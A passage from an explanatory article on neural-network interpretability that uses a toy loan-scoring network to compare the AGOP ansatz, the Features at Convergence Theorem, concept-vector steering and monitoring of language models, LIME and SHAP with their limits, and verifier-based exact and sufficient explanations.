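A similar argument works for the toy network. Suppose the lender trains another network with two ReLU units until it reproduces y exactly for all possible applicants. Its units must switch on along the same two lines as before, so only their scaling can differ. Whatever the scaling, the two diagonal entries of WᵀW are equal. For applicants spread evenly over all incomes and debts, the AGOP has 3.5 and 1.5 on its diagonal, and no positive power of it has equal diagonal entries, so the ansatz would be false even for a perfectly trained network.

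Adding a unit can make the ansatz true without changing the network's output. Tansley and colleagues add a third unit to their own counterexample. The unit receives x1 + x2 but has an output weight of zero, so it never affects the result. WᵀW now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is exactly four times the AGOP, so the ansatz holds. Whether it holds therefore depends on how a network implements a function as well as on the function itself.

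Two models can have identical AGOPs and still disagree because, as Tansley and colleagues point out, adding a constant to a function leaves its gradients unchanged. If the lender's software added 1 to every score, it would approve every applicant, but its AGOP would not change.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Belkin and three co-authors have proposed an alternative with a general proof. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from a condition that any network satisfies if its training has fully converged. Training reduces a loss, which measures the network's errors, plus a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. At a critical point, a small change to the weights has no first-order effect on this total. If W is a weight matrix in the network and h(xᵢ) is the input that it receives for example i, the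 theorem states that

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ

where ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to h. The proof is only a few lines long. At a critical point, the gradient of the total with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ and rearranging it gives the theorem.

A model with one weight illustrates the theorem. Its prediction is w times x, and it is trained on one example with x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. The loss is half the squared error, and training minimizes the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)w², with λ = 0.25. This total is smallest when w = 0.8. There, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.16. Dividing by −λ gives 0.64, which equals w², as the theorem requires. If training stops early at w = 0.5, the same calculation gives 1.0, but w² is only 0.25.

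The theorem holds for nonlinear networks and has no exponent to choose. It requires weight decay, because the formula divides by λ. It also requires that the network depend on W only through the product of W and h(xᵢ), and that training reach a critical point. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that, in networks trained to recognise small images, the two sides of the formula were poorly correlated for most of training and then agreed almost perfectly near the end. A company applying the theorem to a customer's model would need the training data, the loss function and evidence that training had converged. Developers of large language models rarely publish the data, and they generally stop training when the computing budget runs out, which may not be at a critical point.

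Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails badly for a network at the minimum of its loss. The network has four inputs and learns the function 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4. Nearly all the examples have x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = x4 = 0. At that point, small changes to x3 or x4 have no first-order effect on the output, so the AGOP almost entirely reflects x1 and x2. But about one example in 100,000 comes from a wider set of values, on which the network must also compute x3x4 accurately. The coefficient of x3x4 is 50 times that of x1x2, so the network gives x3 and x4 most of its weight. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for the right-hand side of the new theorem.

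The example is artificial, but the cause of the failure matters in practice. The AGOP is an average, so when it is calculated over ordinary cases it can miss input variables that matter only in rare ones. A lender that calculates it from typical applicants may learn little about the applicants for whom a mistake would be most serious.

The two formulas give similar results in most ordinary settings. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a Recursive Feature Machine that updates M with their formula instead of the AGOP. It averaged 85.22 per cent on 120 data sets, against 85.10 per cent for the original. They also show that, for one family of kernels, the two updates are the same sum with slightly different weights, which helps explain why the ansatz so often appears to hold.

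Neither formula can be used to determine what a feature means. The new theorem relates a network's weights to its training data, and it can hold perfectly even for a network that has learned to use people's eyes to detect whether they are wearing lipstick.

### Concept vectors in language models

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin (*Science*, February 2026), applies Recursive Feature Machines to large language models. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* describes experiments with Llama and DeepSeek models in several languages, covering 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, areas of expertise, and attachments to particular places.

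The study looks for a concept vector, a direction in the space of a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) describe the procedure in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, a follow-up on the same 512 concepts. For the fear of marriage, they take 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. In half the prompts, they first tell the model to speak as someone afraid of marriage. They record the activations at each layer and train a Recursive Feature Machine to predict which prompts contained the instruction. The top eigenvector of that predictor's AGOP becomes the concept vector for the layer.

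To steer the model without changing its weights, they add a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations while the model is writing. If the vector works, the model writes as though it feared marriage even without the instruction. Radhakrishnan's interpretation, quoted in MIT News, is that language models contain such concepts but do not actively expose all of them.

The same vectors can be used to detect a concept. In *Aggregate and conquer*, the first preprint of the *Science* study, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) combined predictions from all layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The combined detector was right 93.8 per cent of the time on HaluEval. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 65.2 per cent when asked to judge the same material.

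The detector had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the benchmark, while GPT-4o only received a prompt. The result also didn't depend much on Recursive Feature Machines. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, scored 93.5 per cent with the same activations, and did slightly better than a Recursive Feature Machine when each used only its best layer. On another hallucination benchmark, FAVA, the best detector scored 68.4 per cent and GPT-4o scored 66.9, but their margins of error overlap.

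Steering was more fragile. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, each with its own activations, so researchers must choose which token to use. The *Science* study used a formatting marker near the end of the prompt. Using the same token, Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama towards only 49.3 per cent of the concepts. They then tried other tokens, keeping the concepts, model and learning algorithm the same.

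| Class of concept | Token used in the *Science* study | A marker two tokens earlier | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Expertise | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

The last column uses a rule that selects, at each layer, the token that draws most heavily on the added instruction. Changing the training labels and the choice of layers as well raised the success rate to about 95 per cent. Davarmanesh and colleagues call existing steering methods "remarkably brittle". Radhakrishnan is an author of both papers, so this criticism does not come from a competing group.

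An auditor should not take a failure to steer as proof that a model lacks a concept. Someone using the original token might have concluded that the model had no representation of most fears, but moving two tokens back was enough to find one. If a company reports finding no sign of a dangerous concept in a model, that result may depend on a similar choice.

Successful steering shows that adding the vector makes the model write in a certain way, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction without steering. In the toy network, adding 0.1 to the first unit's activation raises every score by 0.2, whether or not "ability to repay" is an accurate label for the unit.

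### Where the second models enter

The AGOP can be calculated directly from a network, without a secondary model, as with the two loan applicants. For a language model, however, this requires choosing an output to differentiate, and no single number in the output measures fear of marriage. The *Science* study gets such a number by training a predictor on the model's activations. The AGOP then describes the predictor exactly, but whether it also describes the language model has to be tested empirically.

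The predictors are small and take little compute to train, and the preprint reports using as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept. But each concept needs a separate predictor for every layer, so covering all 512 concepts in the smaller Llama model, which has 32 layers, takes roughly 16,000 predictors. If CTGT followed the published procedure, Gorlla's complaint about proxy models would also apply to CTGT's own product.

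This study also uses a secondary model, GPT-4o, which wrote the concepts and the training data and judged whether the steered answers expressed the intended concept. If GPT-4o misrepresents how a person with a particular phobia talks, for example, the error could affect both the vector and its score.

Finding a concept vector doesn't require training a predictor. The simplest method takes the difference between the average activations for prompts with the instruction and for prompts without it. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tested this method and found it similarly sensitive to the choice of token. It involves only arithmetic on the original model's activations, so a company that used it could truthfully say that it trains no second model, though somebody would still have to write the prompts that define the concept.

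## LIME and SHAP, explainers fitted to a finished model

Gorlla named LIME and SHAP when he complained about methods that train hundreds of proxy models. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to a single prediction. LIME's numbers have no formal guarantee. SHAP is based on a theorem, which brings it closer to a mathematical guarantee than most explainers, but the theorem guarantees less than people often assume.

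### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. LIME fits a linear model to that neighbourhood:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make several thousand variants of x by removing parts at random, and run the original model f on each variant z.
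3. Give each variant the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Find the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² while using at most K features. In practice, a standard selection method called Lasso picks the K features, and least squares then sets their coefficients.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For numerical inputs, the variants can be made by changing the numbers slightly. In the toy network, the applicant with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.2 scores 1.5. Four neighbours score 1.4 at (0.8, 0.1), 1.1 at (0.8, 0.3), 1.9 at (1.0, 0.1) and 1.7 at (1.0, 0.3). All four are equally far from the applicant, so they get equal weights, and the best linear fit has a coefficient of 2.75 for income and −1.25 for debt.

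These slopes blend the network's two gradients in the neighbourhood, (3, −1) and (2, −2), and match neither. The fit is still a good approximation. With σ = 0.1, it provably stays within 0.05 of the network's score throughout the box between the four neighbours. LIME doesn't provide such a proof, although Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing the result to the user. A different random sample can also give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty from fitting the linear model.

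Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no faithful linear explanation may exist. The parts of the input chosen for the explanation may also be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain why.

An explanation without a guarantee can still be useful if someone can check what it suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. They confirmed the problem by checking the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the messages, and 99 per cent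 of those were about atheism.

### SHAP and its theorem

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the n input features and the winnings are the model's output. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

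where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The other features take their values from a baseline, which can be one reference input or an average over many.

The formula gives the same result as switching the features from the baseline to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in score from switching each feature. Suppose the lender uses a baseline of no income and no debt, which scores 0. If income goes first, the score rises to 1.8, and adding the debt then lowers it to 1.5. If debt goes first, the score stays at 0, and adding the income raises it to 1.5. Income's credit is the average of 1.8 and 1.5, which is 1.65. Debt's credit is the average of −0.3 and 0, which is −0.15.

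Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution should have. Local accuracy means that the credits and the baseline score add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's credit does not fall. They prove that only the Shapley formula satisfies all three.

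But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the formula is unique only after somebody has fixed the value function, and fixing it includes choosing a baseline. For the same applicant and the same network, three reasonable baselines give three different answers:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Credit for income | Credit for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income and no debt, (0, 0) | 0 | 1.65 | −0.15 |
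| Highest income and highest debt, (1, 1) | 1 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average over applicants spread evenly over all incomes and debts | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

All three rows satisfy the theorem, but the first two rank the features in opposite order because their baselines differ. The applicant's income stands out against a baseline of somebody with no income. If the baseline is instead somebody with the highest possible income and debt, the applicant's income is only slightly low, and their small debt stands out more. Both comparisons are correct, but an applicant who sees the credits without the baseline can't tell which one the lender made.

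Neither set of credits shows which feature decides the outcome. With an income of 0.9, the score is lowest at a debt of 0.9, where it is still 0.8, so the network approves this applicant whatever their debt. Yet the second row gives debt most of the credit. SHAP's theorem guarantees how the method divides a difference in score, but not that the feature with the most credit could have changed the decision.

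### Do these methods train hundreds of proxy models?

LIME trains one small linear model for each prediction it explains, or one for each class if there are several. To do this, it runs the original model thousands of times. In the original experiments, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a model made of many decision trees, here 1,000) took 5,000 runs and less than three seconds on a laptop. A company that explained hundreds of predictions would have hundreds of linear models, so Gorlla's number is possible, but each model would have only a handful of coefficients.

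SHAP need not train anything. The credits in the first row of the table required four runs of the toy network and some averaging. With more features, a common shortcut is to sample some of the possible orders instead of trying them all, which again uses only the original model. Another version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the theorem. A variant that keeps s of the n features gets the weight

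(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features. With four features, each variant that keeps one or three of them has weight 1/4 and each variant that keeps two has weight 1/8. If the fit covers every subset, it gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb and generally don't, so its results can violate local accuracy or consistency.

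Gorlla's remark about hundreds of proxy models does match an older method, Shapley regression values, which Lundberg and Lee describe as retraining the model on every subset of the features. Eight features have 256 subsets. Lundberg and Lee present sampling as a way to avoid this retraining, so the remark is wrong about SHAP as people normally use it.

Gorlla's description of the methods as approximations is better supported. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the software's estimates with exact values on models small enough to compute both, and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

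### Evidence against feature attributions

The earliest well-known test concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods such as guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data.

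*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. Passing such a test also proves little. Exact SHAP values add up to the gap between the output and the baseline score, so they have to change whenever new weights change that gap.

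Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attributions can answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

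A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, and the baseline is zero income, where the score is 0. Completeness then requires income's credit to equal the score. In one model, the score rises steadily to 1.5 at an income of 0.9 and keeps rising. In another, it rises to 1.6 at an income of 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1.5 at 0.9. For an applicant with an income of 0.9, income's credit is 1.5 in both models, but earning a little more would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second.

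The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, which holds for ReLU networks of moderate size. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any credit and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

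It follows that no rule for reading the credits can reliably distinguish one behaviour from another. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of detecting a behaviour in any model that has it, and let specificity be its lowest chance of giving the right answer for any model that has the alternative behaviour. For every rule that uses only the credits,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so looking at the credits gives no better guarantee than ignoring them.

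This is a worst-case result about a class of models, so SHAP could still work well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image, with ten trained networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular data sets. On images, all the methods did about as badly as guessing.

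Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. For example, about 20,000 runs can test whether changing ten features by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent, with a sensitivity above 90 per cent and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

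Huang and Marques-Silva's main objection applies even to SHAP values that are computed exactly. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. In their example, a classifier with three binary inputs outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the only minimal set that guarantees it is x1 and x2. This makes x3 irrelevant, but its exact Shapley value, with all eight possible inputs as the baseline, is 0.125.

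SHAP gives x3 this credit because it also considers cases in which x1 is unknown. In those cases, learning that x3 is 1 raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75. x3 does matter to the classifier in general, but the credit would mislead someone who asked about this particular prediction. The toy network has the same problem, since none of the three rows in the table gives debt a credit of zero.

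*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can even have the largest SHAP score in absolute value. The early evidence came from listing every possible function of a few inputs, which does not scale, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the result to models with continuous inputs and outputs. These are mostly constructed examples, so they show that exact SHAP values can mislead, but not how often they do so for trained networks.

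### Choosing a better baseline

One reply is to choose a baseline that fits the question. If a refused applicant asks why the lender approved a colleague, the colleague's figures are an obvious baseline, and the credits then explain the difference between two real scores. This makes the explanation easier to interpret, but the impossibility theorem still applies, because it holds for almost any baseline. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, setting each feature to its minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, which was the average in their rescaled data. They saw no way to choose the right baseline in advance without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

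Another option is to attribute a prediction to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

### Exact and certified values

Approximation error is easier to address. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses neural network verification to compute certified bounds on SHAP values. Its algorithm bounds a feature's contribution over a family of subsets at once, then splits the family wherever the bounds are too wide. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.2) with the zero baseline, interval arithmetic shows that adding income, with or without the debt already present, raises the score by between 1.4 and 1.9. Income's credit must therefore lie in that range. Splitting the family into the cases without and with debt gives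 increases of exactly 1.8 and 1.5, which average to a credit of 1.65.

The method saves time when there are many features because it does not have to examine every subset. The table gives median running times for five of the tasks on one graphics processor, with a baseline of 100 examples.

| Task | Features | Hidden units | Error at most 10% of the output | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 25 s |
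| Default | 23 | 3 layers of 64 | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 2 layers of 32 | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 layers of 32 | 49 s | Not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 layers of 32 | 13 s | Not reached |

The standard program for exact values ran out of memory on all five data sets. The new method failed to find tight bounds on three others, including one with only 28 features and a network with two layers of eight units, so the difficulty depends on more than the number of features. On the Mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, in tests with up to 32,768 hidden units, or about 786,000 parameters.

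In one case, Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten digit into 64 patches and computed the exact values for a small image classifier in 34 seconds. The patches have more than 10¹⁹ subsets, but the computation was feasible because the classifier's output was constant over many of them. A prompt of a few hundred words, with each word as a feature, would be a far larger problem, and the networks that process such prompts have billions of parameters.

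The method trains no second model, and it guarantees only that the arithmetic behind an explanation is correct. For the toy network, it would certify a value of 1.65 for income under one baseline and −0.2 under another. Boetius and colleagues say they are not defending SHAP's axioms, and they acknowledge published criticisms, including a demonstration that a developer can build a model to deceive LIME and SHAP.

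### Stability guarantees

Another kind of certificate guarantees that an attribution is stable, meaning that the model's prediction from the features selected as important alone does not change when other features are added back. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise earlier stability certificates because they often guaranteed very little and required heavily smoothed classifiers, which average predictions over many altered inputs and lose accuracy as a result.

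Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often the prediction stays the same when features are added at random, a measure they call soft stability. Their method works with any attribution and requires only running the model. They tested it on image and language tasks. By a standard statistical inequality, about 740 random trials are enough to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however large the network is. Like any guarantee based on sampling, this one does not rule out rare exceptions.

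### Changing the value function

Meeting the objection about relevance requires a change to SHAP itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the misleading scores to the usual value function rather than the Shapley formula, and recommends abandoning the current version of SHAP wherever rigour is essential. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) propose replacement value functions. One sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient to guarantee the prediction, and to 0 if they aren't. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.2), income alone guarantees approval and debt alone does not, so income gets a credit of 1 and debt gets 0.

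This version gives the answer that the applicant probably wanted, but it is much harder to compute. The ordinary value function can be computed just by running the model, whereas this one requires a proof about every possible value of the features outside S, which is easy with two inputs. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Computing any score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones would mean solving the same problem.

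## Explanations checked by a verifier

LIME explains a decision by fitting a linear model to a network's behaviour near one input. A ReLU network needs no such fit, because it is already exactly linear in a region around almost every input, and its weights give the formula. A formal verifier can also prove which features are enough to guarantee the decision. Neither reading off the formula nor using a verifier requires training a second model, so both come closer than LIME or SHAP to what CTGT promised in 2024.

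### The exact formula near one input

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, only addition and multiplication by constants remain, so the network reduces to one linear formula. In the toy network, the first unit is on if income exceeds debt, and the second is on if income and debt add up to more than 1. The boundaries between on and off divide the possible applicants into four triangles of equal size, each with its own formula.

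| Applicants | Units that are on | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|
| Income above debt, total above 1 | Both | 3x1 − x2 − 1 |
| Income above debt, total at most 1 | First | 2x1 − 2x2 |
| Income at most equal to debt, total above 1 | Second | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| Income at most equal to debt, total at most 1 | Neither | 0 |

For the applicant at (0.9, 0.2), both units are on, and 3 × 0.9 − 0.2 − 1 gives the correct score of 1.5. The coefficients 3 and −1 are the gradient at that point. In addition to these coefficients, the formula has a constant and, more importantly, comes with a specified set of applicants for whom it is exact.

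In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), Chu, Hu and colleagues proved that every network built from ReLUs or other piecewise linear functions is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers like those in the table. Their method, OpenBox, records which units are on for a given input and multiplies the weight matrices together, leaving out the units that are off. They want explanations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. OpenBox is exact everywhere, but it guarantees consistency only inside each region. The applicant at (0.8, 0.1) is close to the one at (0.9, 0.2), but their income and debt add up to only 0.9, so a different formula applies. The formula for (0.9, 0.2), 3x1 − x2 − 1, would give this applicant a score of 1.3 instead of 1.4.

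A network with N ReLU units has up to 2^N patterns of on and off units, each with its own formula, so nobody can list all the formulas for a large network. Re3, the method in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026), calculates only the formula for the input in question, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. In tests on five tabular datasets, using networks with 8 to 28 hidden units, the formulas reproduced every prediction.

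They also repeated each explanation 50 times with different random seeds. On Spambase, a dataset that describes each email with 57 numbers, the average rank correlation between repeated explanations was 1.000 for Re3, 0.508 for SHAP and 0.094 for LIME. Any method without a random step would get a perfect score on this test, and the test doesn't measure whether neighbouring inputs get similar explanations.

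The regions tend to shrink as networks get deeper. Barua and colleagues estimated how far an iris flower's measurements could change before the formula for that flower stopped applying. In their deepest network, the median distance was about 0.11 standard deviations. This estimate is not a certified bound, because for units beyond the first layer they measured distance in the previous layer's activations instead of the original measurements.

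Fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one for every image tested. Almost every image therefore had its own formula, with a coefficient for each of its 784 pixels. Adding convolutional layers, which condense the image into 128 features, cut the number of regions to between 3,227 and 6,623. But Barua and colleagues left those layers out of the explanation, so the formula covers the 128 learned features and doesn't show how the pixels produced them.

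The approach also requires units with a sharp threshold, because smooth activation functions, which most large language models use, cannot be divided into exactly linear pieces.

### Features that guarantee the decision

The exact formula gives debt a coefficient of −1, so a little more debt would lower this applicant's score. But with income fixed at 0.9, the score stays at 0.8 or above, so debt cannot change the decision. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision for all values of the other features within a stated range. Income alone is therefore a sufficient explanation. With debt fixed at 0.2, the score can fall to 0 as income varies, so debt alone is not sufficient.

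Both explanations are correct, but which one is useful depends on what the applicant wants to know. If the lender sets its interest rate according to the score, the applicant needs the formula to work out how much they would save by paying off some debt. If the applicant only wants to know whether their debt puts the approval at risk, the sufficient explanation is the useful one.

The complete list of features is always sufficient, so researchers look for explanations with no unnecessary features. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a sufficient set that would lose its guarantee if any feature were removed. In the toy network, income alone guarantees approval if it is above 0.75 and refusal if it is 0.25 or less. For all other applicants, the only sufficient explanation is income and debt together, which is the entire application.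 If incomes are spread evenly, half the applicants would get this uninformative explanation.

### Building an explanation with a verifier

Realistic networks have too many features to work this out by hand. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to test one feature at a time. They also limit how far the other features can move, because allowing every possible value may be unrealistic. Each free feature can change by at most ε from its actual value. The procedure is as follows:

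1. Hold every feature at its actual value and choose an order in which to test them.
2. Free the next feature, together with those that earlier rounds left free. Ask the verifier to prove that the decision stays the same however they move within ε.
3. If the verifier succeeds, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, fix the feature again and add it to the explanation.
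4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

Suppose the lender sets ε to 0.3 for the applicant at (0.9, 0.2) and first lets only debt vary, from 0 to 0.5. The lowest possible score is 1.2, and the verifier proves that the decision stays "yes". The lender then also lets income vary, from 0.6 to 1.0. The verifier finds a counterexample at (0.6, 0.5), where the score is 0.3, so the explanation includes income but not debt.

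If the lender frees income first, with debt fixed at 0.2, the lowest score is 0.8, so income stays free. Freeing debt as well leads to the same counterexample, so debt must stay fixed and the explanation is debt alone. Both explanations are sufficient and minimal. With ε at 0.1, neither feature is needed, because the verifier can prove that every applicant in that neighbourhood gets a "yes". With no limit on the changes, only the income explanation remains.

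This complicates the use of sufficient explanations in audits. Wu and colleagues suggest that an explanation that includes skin tone could reveal bias in a model that diagnoses skin conditions. The evidence is strong when the verifier has found a counterexample for skin tone. Restoring the patient's original skin tone in the counterexample restores the original diagnosis, so the model gives different diagnoses for two inputs that differ only in skin tone. Similarly, the toy network would approve the refused applicant at (0.6, 0.5) if their income were 0.9. But if skin tone is missing from the explanation, the model may still be biased, since testing the features in a different order might have included it.

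VeriX tests the least sensitive features first, measuring sensitivity by how much the model's output changes when each feature is set to zero or inverted. For the toy network, setting debt to zero raises the score by 0.3, while setting income to zero lowers it by 1.5. VeriX therefore tests debt first, and the resulting explanation is income.

Wu and colleagues prove that the explanation is sufficient if the verifier is sound, and minimal if the verifier is also complete. They used the verifier Marabou, with a limit of 300 seconds per call. On MNIST, where each free pixel could change by 5 per cent, the average explanation contained 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. On GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, they allowed changes of 0.5 per cent, and the average explanation contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds.

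A faster, incomplete verifier reduced the average time on MNIST to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew to 331 pixels. They were still sufficient but included pixels that the verifier could not prove irrelevant. Testing the pixels in random order with the complete verifier gave explanations averaging 294 pixels, so a minimal explanation can be much larger than necessary.

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, a method that uses sampling to find parts of an image that are almost sufficient. Anchors took only 13 seconds per digit, but its explanations averaged 495 pixels. When they superimposed each of 100 Anchors explanations on 1,000 other images, only 37 of the explanations produced the same prediction every time. They list VeriX as 100 per cent robust, but that figure comes from its proof, which covers changes of at most 5 per cent. Superimposing can change the remaining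 pixels far more, so the two robustness figures come from different tests.

### Making the procedure faster

Testing an MNIST digit one pixel at a time takes 784 verifier calls. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced a successor, VeriX+, which frees a batch of pixels at once and splits the batch in half if the proof fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) improved on this with FaVeX, which uses batches only until the verifier fails on a single pixel, since further large batches are then unlikely to succeed. FaVeX also reuses the way the verifier divided up the previous problem. When looking for a counterexample, it starts from the most promising input of the previous search and changes only the newly freed pixels.

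De Palma and colleagues ran all three procedures with the same verifier on 100 images per task. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of objects and animals.

| Images | ReLU units | ε | Average pixels in explanation | One pixel at a time | Batches, as in VeriX+ | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| GTSRB | 20 | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
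| MNIST | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| GTSRB | 100 | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.008 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

FaVeX was about 3 to 16 times as fast as the batch method and up to 34 times as fast as testing one pixel at a time. Most of the gain came from the new search for counterexamples. On the larger traffic-sign network, reusing earlier work cut the batch method's time from 477 to 275 seconds, and adding the new search cut it further, to 55 seconds.

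These networks are tiny, but De Palma and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters, which its developers had trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the ordinary procedure took about four hours per MNIST digit and seven hours per CIFAR-10 photograph. The explanations contained 452 and 731 pixels on average. The verifier found no counterexamples, so each of those pixels was included because a call had timed out. The proof shows that the pixels are sufficient together, but not that any of them is necessary.

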